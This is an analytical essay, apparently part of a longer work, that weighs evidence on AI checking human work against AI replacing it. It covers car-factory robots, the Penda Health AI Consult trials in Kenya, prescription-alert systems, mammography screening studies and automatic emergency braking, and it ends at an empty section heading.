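Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Model 3 at Fremont, California. It aimed to build 5,000 of these cars a week by the end of 2017 but fell far short. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts that did not work, and wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". He later told investors that a robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on the battery pack often failed to pick them up or put them in the wrong place, which held up the line. Tesla then tested cars without the mats, found that the cars were no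 noisier, and stopped fitting the mats. The company reached 5,000 cars a week around the end of June, with the help of an extra assembly line, housed in a large tent, which relied more on people.

Musk's complaint was about output, so the episode is weak evidence on whether people or robots made more defects. It does show how one robot's failures can spread, because dropping a mat can stop every station behind it. The technology is also eight years old. The mats were difficult because they were floppy, and modern robots handle soft objects much better.

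### Robots in car plants in late 2026

New, highly automated plants still employ thousands of people. Hyundai's electric car factory in Georgia uses more than 1,000 robots and automated vehicles, and the Miami Herald reports that over 8,000 people will work alongside them when it is fully staffed. Some of the robots are four-legged machines that check quality. General Motors has installed about 50 robot arms at a Detroit plant to help attach components, while 1,300 of its workers remained laid off, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026). BMW Group presents its humanoid robots as an addition to existing automation. Mercedes-Benz has described a similar plan, in which humanoids carry parts to the line for skilled staff to assemble.

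A trial at Mercedes-Benz is the most informative recent test. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids used it on production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers, ready for assembly. One model tracked the overall task and another moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the brackets had to go into the containers in the order the line needed them, and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace of the line.

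The missing number of attempts matters because, with 96 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%. Performance also depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, in laboratory tests, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time (up from 0% for its predecessor), took a hanging cup down and set it on a table 75% of the time (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time (up from 0%). These gains suggest that progress is very fast.

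### From 96% to defects per million

A failure rate of 4% is 40,000 failures per million, whereas some production lines have fewer than ten defects per million. If a car needed ten brackets and the robot handled each with 96% reliability, about a third of cars would have at least one failure (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%).

But a failed attempt needn't lead to a defective car, because if the robot drops a bracket, it can try again or a worker can put the bracket in. At 600 brackets an hour, a 4% failure rate means 24 interruptions an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. If each took a worker half a minute to fix, one person could just about serve five such robots, provided that the failures never coincided. That is much less labour than doing the work by hand, but it isn't full replacement.

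The dangerous failures are the ones nobody notices, such as a wrong but similar-looking bracket put in the right place. The 96% figure doesn't show how many of the failures were of this kind. In the worst case, where all of them were, a check after the robot would have to catch all but one in 4,000 to bring the rate down to 10 per million. No human inspector comes close to that, but a container with slots that accept only the correct bracket might, and a camera or a scale could add another check. Shingo's methods work equally well on robots, and a factory that already uses them can accept a less reliable robot than one that doesn't.

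There is also no comparison with people. A worker who sorts brackets all day surely makes mistakes too, and if mistake-proofing devices catch those, they may also catch the robot's. But the robot could make different types of mistakes, and the existing devices would then need testing again.

A factory can at least test a robot's reliability quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the robot makes fewer than 10 unnoticed errors per million picks, the factory would need about 300,000 picks in a row without such an error. A robot working around the clock at one pick every ten seconds would finish in about five weeks.

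### Why hospitals are harder

A hospital could almost never run such a test. The trial of automatic insulin dosing had 43 patients, each with a different illness, diet and response to the drug. Ford can train a camera on thousands of pictures of the same connector because there is one right way for it to look, but the right dose for one patient may be wrong for another with the same diagnosis.

Factory engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the machine by moving a lamp, redesigning a bracket or, as Tesla did, removing a troublesome part. Even then, Ford's cameras have to handle changing light, reflective surfaces and workers moving through the picture. Hospitals can't redesign a ward to prevent some obstacles, such as a patient sleeping on the wristband that a nurse needs.

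Stopping also does much less harm in a factory than in a hospital. When a camera at Ford wrongly fails a good connector, someone looks at it and the car moves on. Stopping the line is expensive, but waiting doesn't damage the cars. A patient whose order is blocked may not be able to wait, as the Philadelphia trial showed. A factory can therefore set strict checks, accept the false alarms, and scrap anything doubtful.

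The Pantex Plant in Texas, where staff assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, is more like medicine than most factories are, because its volumes are small and an error could be catastrophic. See and colleagues report that the plant relied heavily on human inspectors because automated inspection was not yet practical there. Some hospital work is more like factory work. The machine that packed single doses into barcoded bags in Rotterdam handled identical tablets in a closed box, far from any patient, and could stop for a jam without hurting anyone. Lessons from industry should therefore apply quite well to packing drugs in the pharmacy, but much less well to deciding what to prescribe.

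## Trials of AI that checks clinicians' work

The most direct evidence on whether AI can check decisions about diagnosis and treatment comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers may treat a feverish infant and an adult with chest pain on the same day. Penda first checked their work with fixed rules, then with two versions of an AI tool.

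In 2019 and 2020, Penda built fixed rules into its electronic records, in the form of decision trees for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other improvements at the time. But the rules applied to few situations, and mistakes in taking histories, making diagnoses and choosing treatments remained common. A language model can read the notes of any visit, so its main advantage over the rules could be that it covers more situations.

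### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced its AI tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button to send a patient's notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which returned advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians used the tool in only 47% of consultations from July to September 2024.

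The second version, from January 2025, runs without a button press whenever a clinician fills in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and moves on. The model reads everything entered so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

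Penda had difficulty timing the check. It first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, when a check would have come too late to stop a wrong prescription, so Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

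Penda set the threshold for each colour with examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, had to trigger a red alert. Incomplete medical histories also triggered red alerts at first, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the standard. These alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their habits too much at once. Testing also exposed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert started a new check of half-written notes, which could trigger another red alert and repeat the cycle.

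### Fewer errors, after some coaching

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in the background with its alerts hidden, which showed how often it would have alerted them. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

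In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary on the study, warns that these unusually high starting rates and the non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the improvement. Treatment errors included missing follow-up plans as well as wrong drugs, so 13% fewer errors does not necessarily mean 13% less harm. But the ratings also showed fewer wrong medicines and incorrect main diagnoses.

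The tool achieved much less in its first month. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, although clinicians without the tool could not see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound. They then appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

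The underlying model was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that how well an AI check works depends on how an employer introduces it. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because engineers also made the alerts faster and more reliable during the first month. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first but got worse again towards the end.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. By the end, 35% of visits in the AI group began with a red response from the model, compared with 45–50% in the other group. At least half of the final 20-point gap therefore seems to have come from clinicians triggering fewer red responses to begin with, and the rest from what they did after receiving one. An interception rate would not measure the benefit of this learning. Some of the learning may have been about how to write notes that avoid red responses,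 but habits such as taking every patient's temperature are useful in themselves.

The extra care made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits where the model ran many times. A clinic that was already full would have to see fewer patients or hire more staff to get the same benefit.

### False alarms and misses

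The researchers also compared the colour of the model's final response with the physicians' ratings, including for visits where the clinician never saw the response.

| Final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Treatment errors were about twice as common in red visits as in green ones. But the physicians found no treatment error in nearly a third of the visits left red for treatment, and they did find one in a third of the green visits. A clinician who took a green tick as proof that the treatment was right would often be mistaken. The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

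Limiting interruptions can let errors go unnoticed, as the yellow row shows. More than half of the visits left with a yellow alert for treatment contained an error, yet clinicians could finish the visit without opening the alert. Turning every yellow alert red would draw attention to these errors, but 46% of the extra interruptions would be false alarms.

These percentages are rough, partly because the physicians often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same visit for treatment errors, their agreement had a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Since about half of visits had errors, they agreed roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even a perfect check would appear to make many mistakes if these raters judged it. Also, clinicians with the tool had probably fixed the most obvious problems, so the remaining red alerts may include a higher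 share of false alarms than red alerts in general.

The raters didn't know which group they were judging, so random disagreement between them can't explain why one group did better. Such disagreement would normally make a real difference look smaller. A shared preference for detailed notes would be a more serious problem, because the raters saw only the notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

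OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. It also had two of its own models rate the notes, and their ratings showed larger falls in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did (13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had helped to shape the notes. The random allocation and blinded raters offer some protection against a funder's influence, but an independent test was still needed.

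### Alerts that changed nothing

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the 2025 study, five about patients whose clinicians lacked the tool and seven about patients whose clinicians had it. In three of the five cases without the tool, the model had produced red alerts that might have prevented the problem, but the clinician could not see them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died.

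Visible alerts did not always help either. In three of the other seven cases, the model gave advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician either did not see it or did not act on it. In one of these, the model repeatedly recommended oxygen and another breathing examination for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant died. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear properly, so nobody knows whether the clinician ignored them. In three more cases, the model missed the problem, which in one case was a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The notes in the seventh case contained too little information for any check to help.

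These reports show that an AI check can fail at every stage, from notes that leave out the relevant facts to a correct alert that nobody acts on. They can't show how often people act on the alerts, because a successful catch would not normally lead to a report.

Korom and colleagues found no report in which the model's advice had caused harm, but staff can report only what they notice. Agweyu and colleagues report that physicians who examined 1,469 visits that used the first version of the tool found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of them. Some of this advice came from misinterpreting local notes and conditions. For example, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision", and it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without accounting for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Follow-up found no patient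 who had been harmed.

Clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap can be explained without assuming that clinicians preferred bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the advice they had rated most harmful, they found that much of it endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians counted as following such advice if they did nothing, whereas following a correct objection meant changing the plan. The tool's false reassurance could still stop a clinician from having second thoughts.

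### The randomised trial

A randomised trial focused on patient outcomes began at Penda's 16 clinics four days after the 2025 study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes the trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

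The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

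The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, whereas an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. Both results can be correct because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, that difference between clinics makes the tool look worse in the raw percentages.

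Suppose there are only two clinics, with these invented figures:

- At the first clinic, treatment fails for 3% of 3,000 patients with the tool and 4% of 1,000 without it.
- At the second clinic, it fails for 0.9% of 1,000 patients with the tool and 1.2% of 3,000 without it.

The tool reduces the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic. But across both clinics, treatment fails more often with the tool (99 of 4,000 patients, or 2.5%) than without it (76 of 4,000, or 1.9%), because most of the patients treated with the tool attended the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

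The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it does not show that the tool worked, because the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

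The trial was too small to detect anything less than a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a tool that prevents about one error in seven was unlikely to have so large an effect. The earlier study may also have made a difference harder to find. Because the trial's statistician assigned clinicians to groups afresh, some of those without the tool had presumably been using it a few days before and could have retained what they had learned.

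Expert reviewers again preferred the work of clinicians with the tool. In 2,000 visits, their odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. More concrete measures of care barely changed. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

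### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial also provides the best available evidence on how people respond to an AI check. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

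Advice to measure a patient's blood pressure again can be safe and appropriate even if nothing was wrong, so the 92% does not measure the precision of the alerts. It is also unclear how to calculate a heed rate from these results. For a check that covered every visit and detected 80% of errors, the interception rate would be about 16% if only full compliance corrected the error, but 61% if partial compliance was enough.

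The panel judged 716 responses unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. For example, a clinician might add a missing test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic. Software that counts any change as an accepted alert would record this as a success.

Penda added no incentives or enforcement during the trial because the researchers wanted to see how the tool worked in ordinary use. The coaching that had halved the number of unresolved alerts may therefore have faded. Continued coaching might have produced better results, but the trial would then have tested the coaching as well as the tool.

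### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

An AI check can improve clinicians' notes more than it improves patients' care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. Other physicians judged some of the cases from the notes alone, as the raters in Kenya had done.

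Abaluck and colleagues found that physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans made with AI help, while physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory results were consistent with the second group's assessment. The AI's feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. This is a strong reason to doubt ratings based on notes, including those from Kenya, although the clinics and the tool there were different.

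Even a real error often makes no difference to how the patient feels two weeks later. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, as the trial's co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If a quarter of treatment failures resulted from a clinician's error and a tool prevented 13% of those, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 19.4, or about three fewer among the 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group. A trial of that size could not distinguish this difference from chance. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

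The outcome measure can also make bad care look better than good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. If a tool persuaded clinicians to withhold unnecessary drugs, more patients could therefore return to a clinic, and some of them might be counted as treatment failures.

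For these reasons, the trial is weak evidence that AI Consult does nothing for patients, but stronger evidence against large benefits, at least at clinics like Penda's, which already audit their clinicians and give them feedback. Clinics with worse care might gain more if they had the reliable records and laboratories needed to act on the advice. The trial used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. A better model should miss fewer errors, but clinicians would still have to act on its alerts.

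### Machine learning for prescriptions

Prescribing allows a closer comparison between AI and fixed rules, because hospitals have used rules to check prescriptions for decades. MedAware, a commercial system, learns from past records which prescriptions are unusual for a given kind of patient. In its first test on a hospital ward, it raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, and physicians stopped or changed the prescription after 135 of these alerts, according to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*. Physicians override most alerts from fixed rules, so acting on nearly half is a good result.

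The ward was at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which also had a rule-based system. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, that these were five times as likely to be relevant, and that they led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. The rule-based system therefore still produced about 20 times as many relevant alerts. If the last figure is per alert, as it presumably is, the rule-based system also led to about 12 times as many changes in total. Many of those changes may have been trivial, but the comparison shows only that MedAware's alerts were more precise, not that it caught more errors.

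Fixed rules and learned models may work best together, because rules can reliably catch known dangerous combinations and models can flag doses or drugs that no rule covers. When researchers ran MedAware on records from two Boston hospitals, 68% of its 10,668 alerts were missing from the existing system. Reviewers who read a sample of the charts considered about 80% of the alerts clinically valid.

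MedGuard, another system based on machine learning, looks for medicines that do not fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes its use on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of them, or about 10,000, and physicians accepted 57% of the alerts. But they could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which does not change the treatment. The study also had no comparison group.

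The Nigerian results are another reason for caution about acceptance rates. Health workers there changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients after feedback from the language model and were very satisfied with its advice, yet the physicians on site saw little improvement. Few studies of prescription checks have tested anything beyond the response to alerts, and the 2026 review *Machine learning for medication error detection* lists several that were done at a single hospital or used only past records.

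### AI from the start or as a final check

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that checks finished work with one that helps from the beginning, which none of these studies did. Eight professionals who analyse sleep recordings marked arousals, brief disturbances in brain activity that help physicians diagnose sleep disorders. Many of the experts the researchers approached declined to take part, mainly because they feared AI would take their jobs.

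In some sessions, the scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In others, they marked a recording themselves and then went through it again with the suggestions as a final check. The AI had learned from one German clinic's past scoring, and the final check gave better results by that clinic's standard. When scorers had AI help from the start, they missed more arousals and their totals were further from the clinic's. One scorer looked only at the places the AI had highlighted, which turned the work into human review of the AI's output. But the final check took longer, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start.

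Each condition used a different patient's recording, so some of the difference may come from the recordings. The final check's advantage also depends on using the clinic's standard. The researchers built a second standard from the marks that the clinic and the eight scorers had made without AI. By this standard, the final check brought no overall improvement. Scorers found 84% of the arousals, up from 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. On average, each scorer ended up with 11 more correct marks and 29 more wrong ones.

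The second standard somewhat favours unaided work, since the scorers' own unaided marks went into it. Even so, the scorers apparently could not tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. They also added many marks during the final check but deleted very few, even though about half of their original marks were wrong by the second standard. The AI highlighted possible arousals they had missed but gave no specific warning about wrong marks. A check meant to catch both kinds of error would have to flag doubtful entries as well as possible omissions.

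## Breast screening and driving: two tasks done both ways

Breast screening and driving are unusual because AI has been used on a large scale both to check people's work and to take over some of it. Radiologists have used AI on hundreds of thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays). Some cars now brake when the driver is inattentive, and others drive themselves. The comparisons are rough, but they show how replacing people compares with checking their work in real use, rather than in the invented examples.

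### A second look at suspicious images

Software was marking suspicious spots on mammograms long before modern AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* calls this computer-aided detection. American clinics adopted it widely in the 2000s, but large comparisons found that it led to more needless follow-up tests without a clear gain in cancers detected. It marked so many harmless spots that radiologists got used to dismissing the marks.

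A newer German system interrupts much less often. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use AI.

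The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert for these only if a radiologist had already called the images normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, or 48%. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers.

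Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3). The 204 diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which would account for most of the increase.

It is not yet clear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, so the share of correct alerts that radiologists heeded is unknown. If 2% of the rejected alerts pointed to a cancer, that share is about 90%. If 10% did, it is only 64%.

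A rough upper limit for the interception rate is easier to work out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme previously detected about 71% of cancers, with the rest appearing between screenings. Without the alerts, the radiologists in the AI group would have found 1,475 cancers, which suggests they would have missed about 600. The alerts led them to find 204 of those, so the interception rate was at most about a third. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the 204 might not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

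Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that don't always become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance.

The study also wasn't randomised, and the way radiologists used the software biased the comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their list of cases before choosing which program to use. Some read the tagged cases in the AI program and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images, which left the AI group with too many easy cases. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the 17.6% figure comes from a statistical adjustment for the AI's tag and for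 which radiologists read the images. The adjustment performed well in tests, including one with a sham intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. Still, some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

### One reader instead of two

The randomised Swedish MASAI trial used AI to replace some of the radiologists' work. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women in the AI group, but a person still saw every image.

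If one examination in ten scores 10 and gets a second reading, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. In an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

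Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. The trial's final results therefore count interval cancers, which are found within about two years of a screening that did not detect them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% falls just within that margin.

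Screening with AI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer appeared before the next screening. The other 12 may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The European experts favour the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers in the AI group (38 against 48). Both findings are encouraging, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

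The same doubt applies to sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. With 6.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, it would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had not changed. Most of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if many of the extra cancers were harmless.

The effects of replacement can't be separated from those of checking in MASAI, because the AI also helped the remaining radiologist to find suspicious areas. Some cancers may have been missed for lack of a second reader, even though the AI's help led to more being found overall. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study that Eisemann and colleagues describe, AI only took the place of one of the two radiologists. Detection rose by 4% and recalls fell by 4%. That is a much smaller gain than MASAI's, but replacing one radiologist halved the amount of initial reading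 that radiologists had to do.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A further step would be to let AI clear the least suspicious images alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that nobody had read the examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% less to read.

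The estimate is possible because radiologists did read those images. Among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, they found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist would need about 84 hours to read 7,700 examinations. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women, nearly all needlessly. If missing one of the 20 cancers was less than about 94 times as harmful as a needless recall, leaving the images unread would have done less harm than reading them, even before counting the radiologists' time.

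Radiologists may have read the tagged images less carefully and found fewer cancers as a result. In the group without AI support, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 4,300 of the examinations that the software had classed as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among their tagged images instead of 20. The gap could be due to chance or to the way radiologists sorted their cases. Deference to the tag is a less likely explanation, because radiologists using AI recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2%) than radiologists without it (1.1%).

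The safety of letting AI clear images depends heavily on how many it clears. In the whole German study, 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists found were in examinations tagged as normal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined a scoring system like MASAI's and found that an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. If radiologists had read only the top-scoring images, they would have missed the other 12.9% or 6.5%. Clearing about half of all images therefore seems much safer than clearing everything below the top score, although the two studies involved different software and different women.

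British results also suggest caution about moving software into a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but it wrongly flagged about nine more healthy women per 1,000. When the researchers ran it in the background at 12 sites, the live images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case as suspicious. If the AI had been clearing images alone, a wrong threshold could have led every site to send women with cancer home until somebody noticed.

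Google's system beat one unaided radiologist, but the break-even condition sets a higher standard, since the real alternative is two radiologists with an AI check. The German figures come closer to testing that condition. On clearly normal images, radiologists added so little that AI alone probably meets the condition or comes very close. For the other 43%, these results give no reason to remove the radiologists. In the AI group, the alerts helped find 204 more cancers, while leaving the normal-tagged images unread would have missed 20. A screening programme could therefore have radiologists read only the difficult images, with the AI check, which on these figures would be better than either using no AI or having radiologists read every image with it.

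### Cars that brake for their drivers

Automatic emergency braking is a machine check that works even if the driver ignores its warning. Cameras or radar monitor the road ahead, and when a collision is close, the car typically warns the driver and then brakes by itself. Its heed rate is effectively 100% unless the driver has switched it off.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, says that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. Waymo has an interest in making a rival technology look limited, but insurance researchers have published similar figures. Rear-end crashes are only about a quarter of the total, so the system prevents roughly one crash in eight. Waymo also says that current safety systems are not yet significantly reducing crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. This somewhat understates the benefit, since insurance research has found fewer pedestrian crashes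 with emergency braking, though not on unlit roads at night.

This check's main weakness is that it covers only some of the driver's mistakes. A system that brakes for a stopped lorry doesn't prevent a driver from running a red light and being hit from the side. Better brakes or sensors would do little to prevent such crashes unless the system also checked the driver's decisions at junctions.

False alarms are also more dangerous when the machine can act. A driver can ignore a needless beep, but a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Designers can reduce this risk by making the system wait until a crash is almost certain, but then it will sometimes brake too late to prevent one. Drivers also have little reason to turn off a system that rarely intervenes. They have been much more likely to turn off lane-departure warnings, which can sound several times on an ordinary journey.

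Some cars go beyond checking and steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. This is human review, but the driver has very little time to do it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a statement from an American research institute funded by insurers, warns that supervising is monotonous, which makes drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Mackworth's volunteers also became less attentive while watching their clock, but a driver who notices a problem must then take over a moving car.

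### Crash rates without a driver

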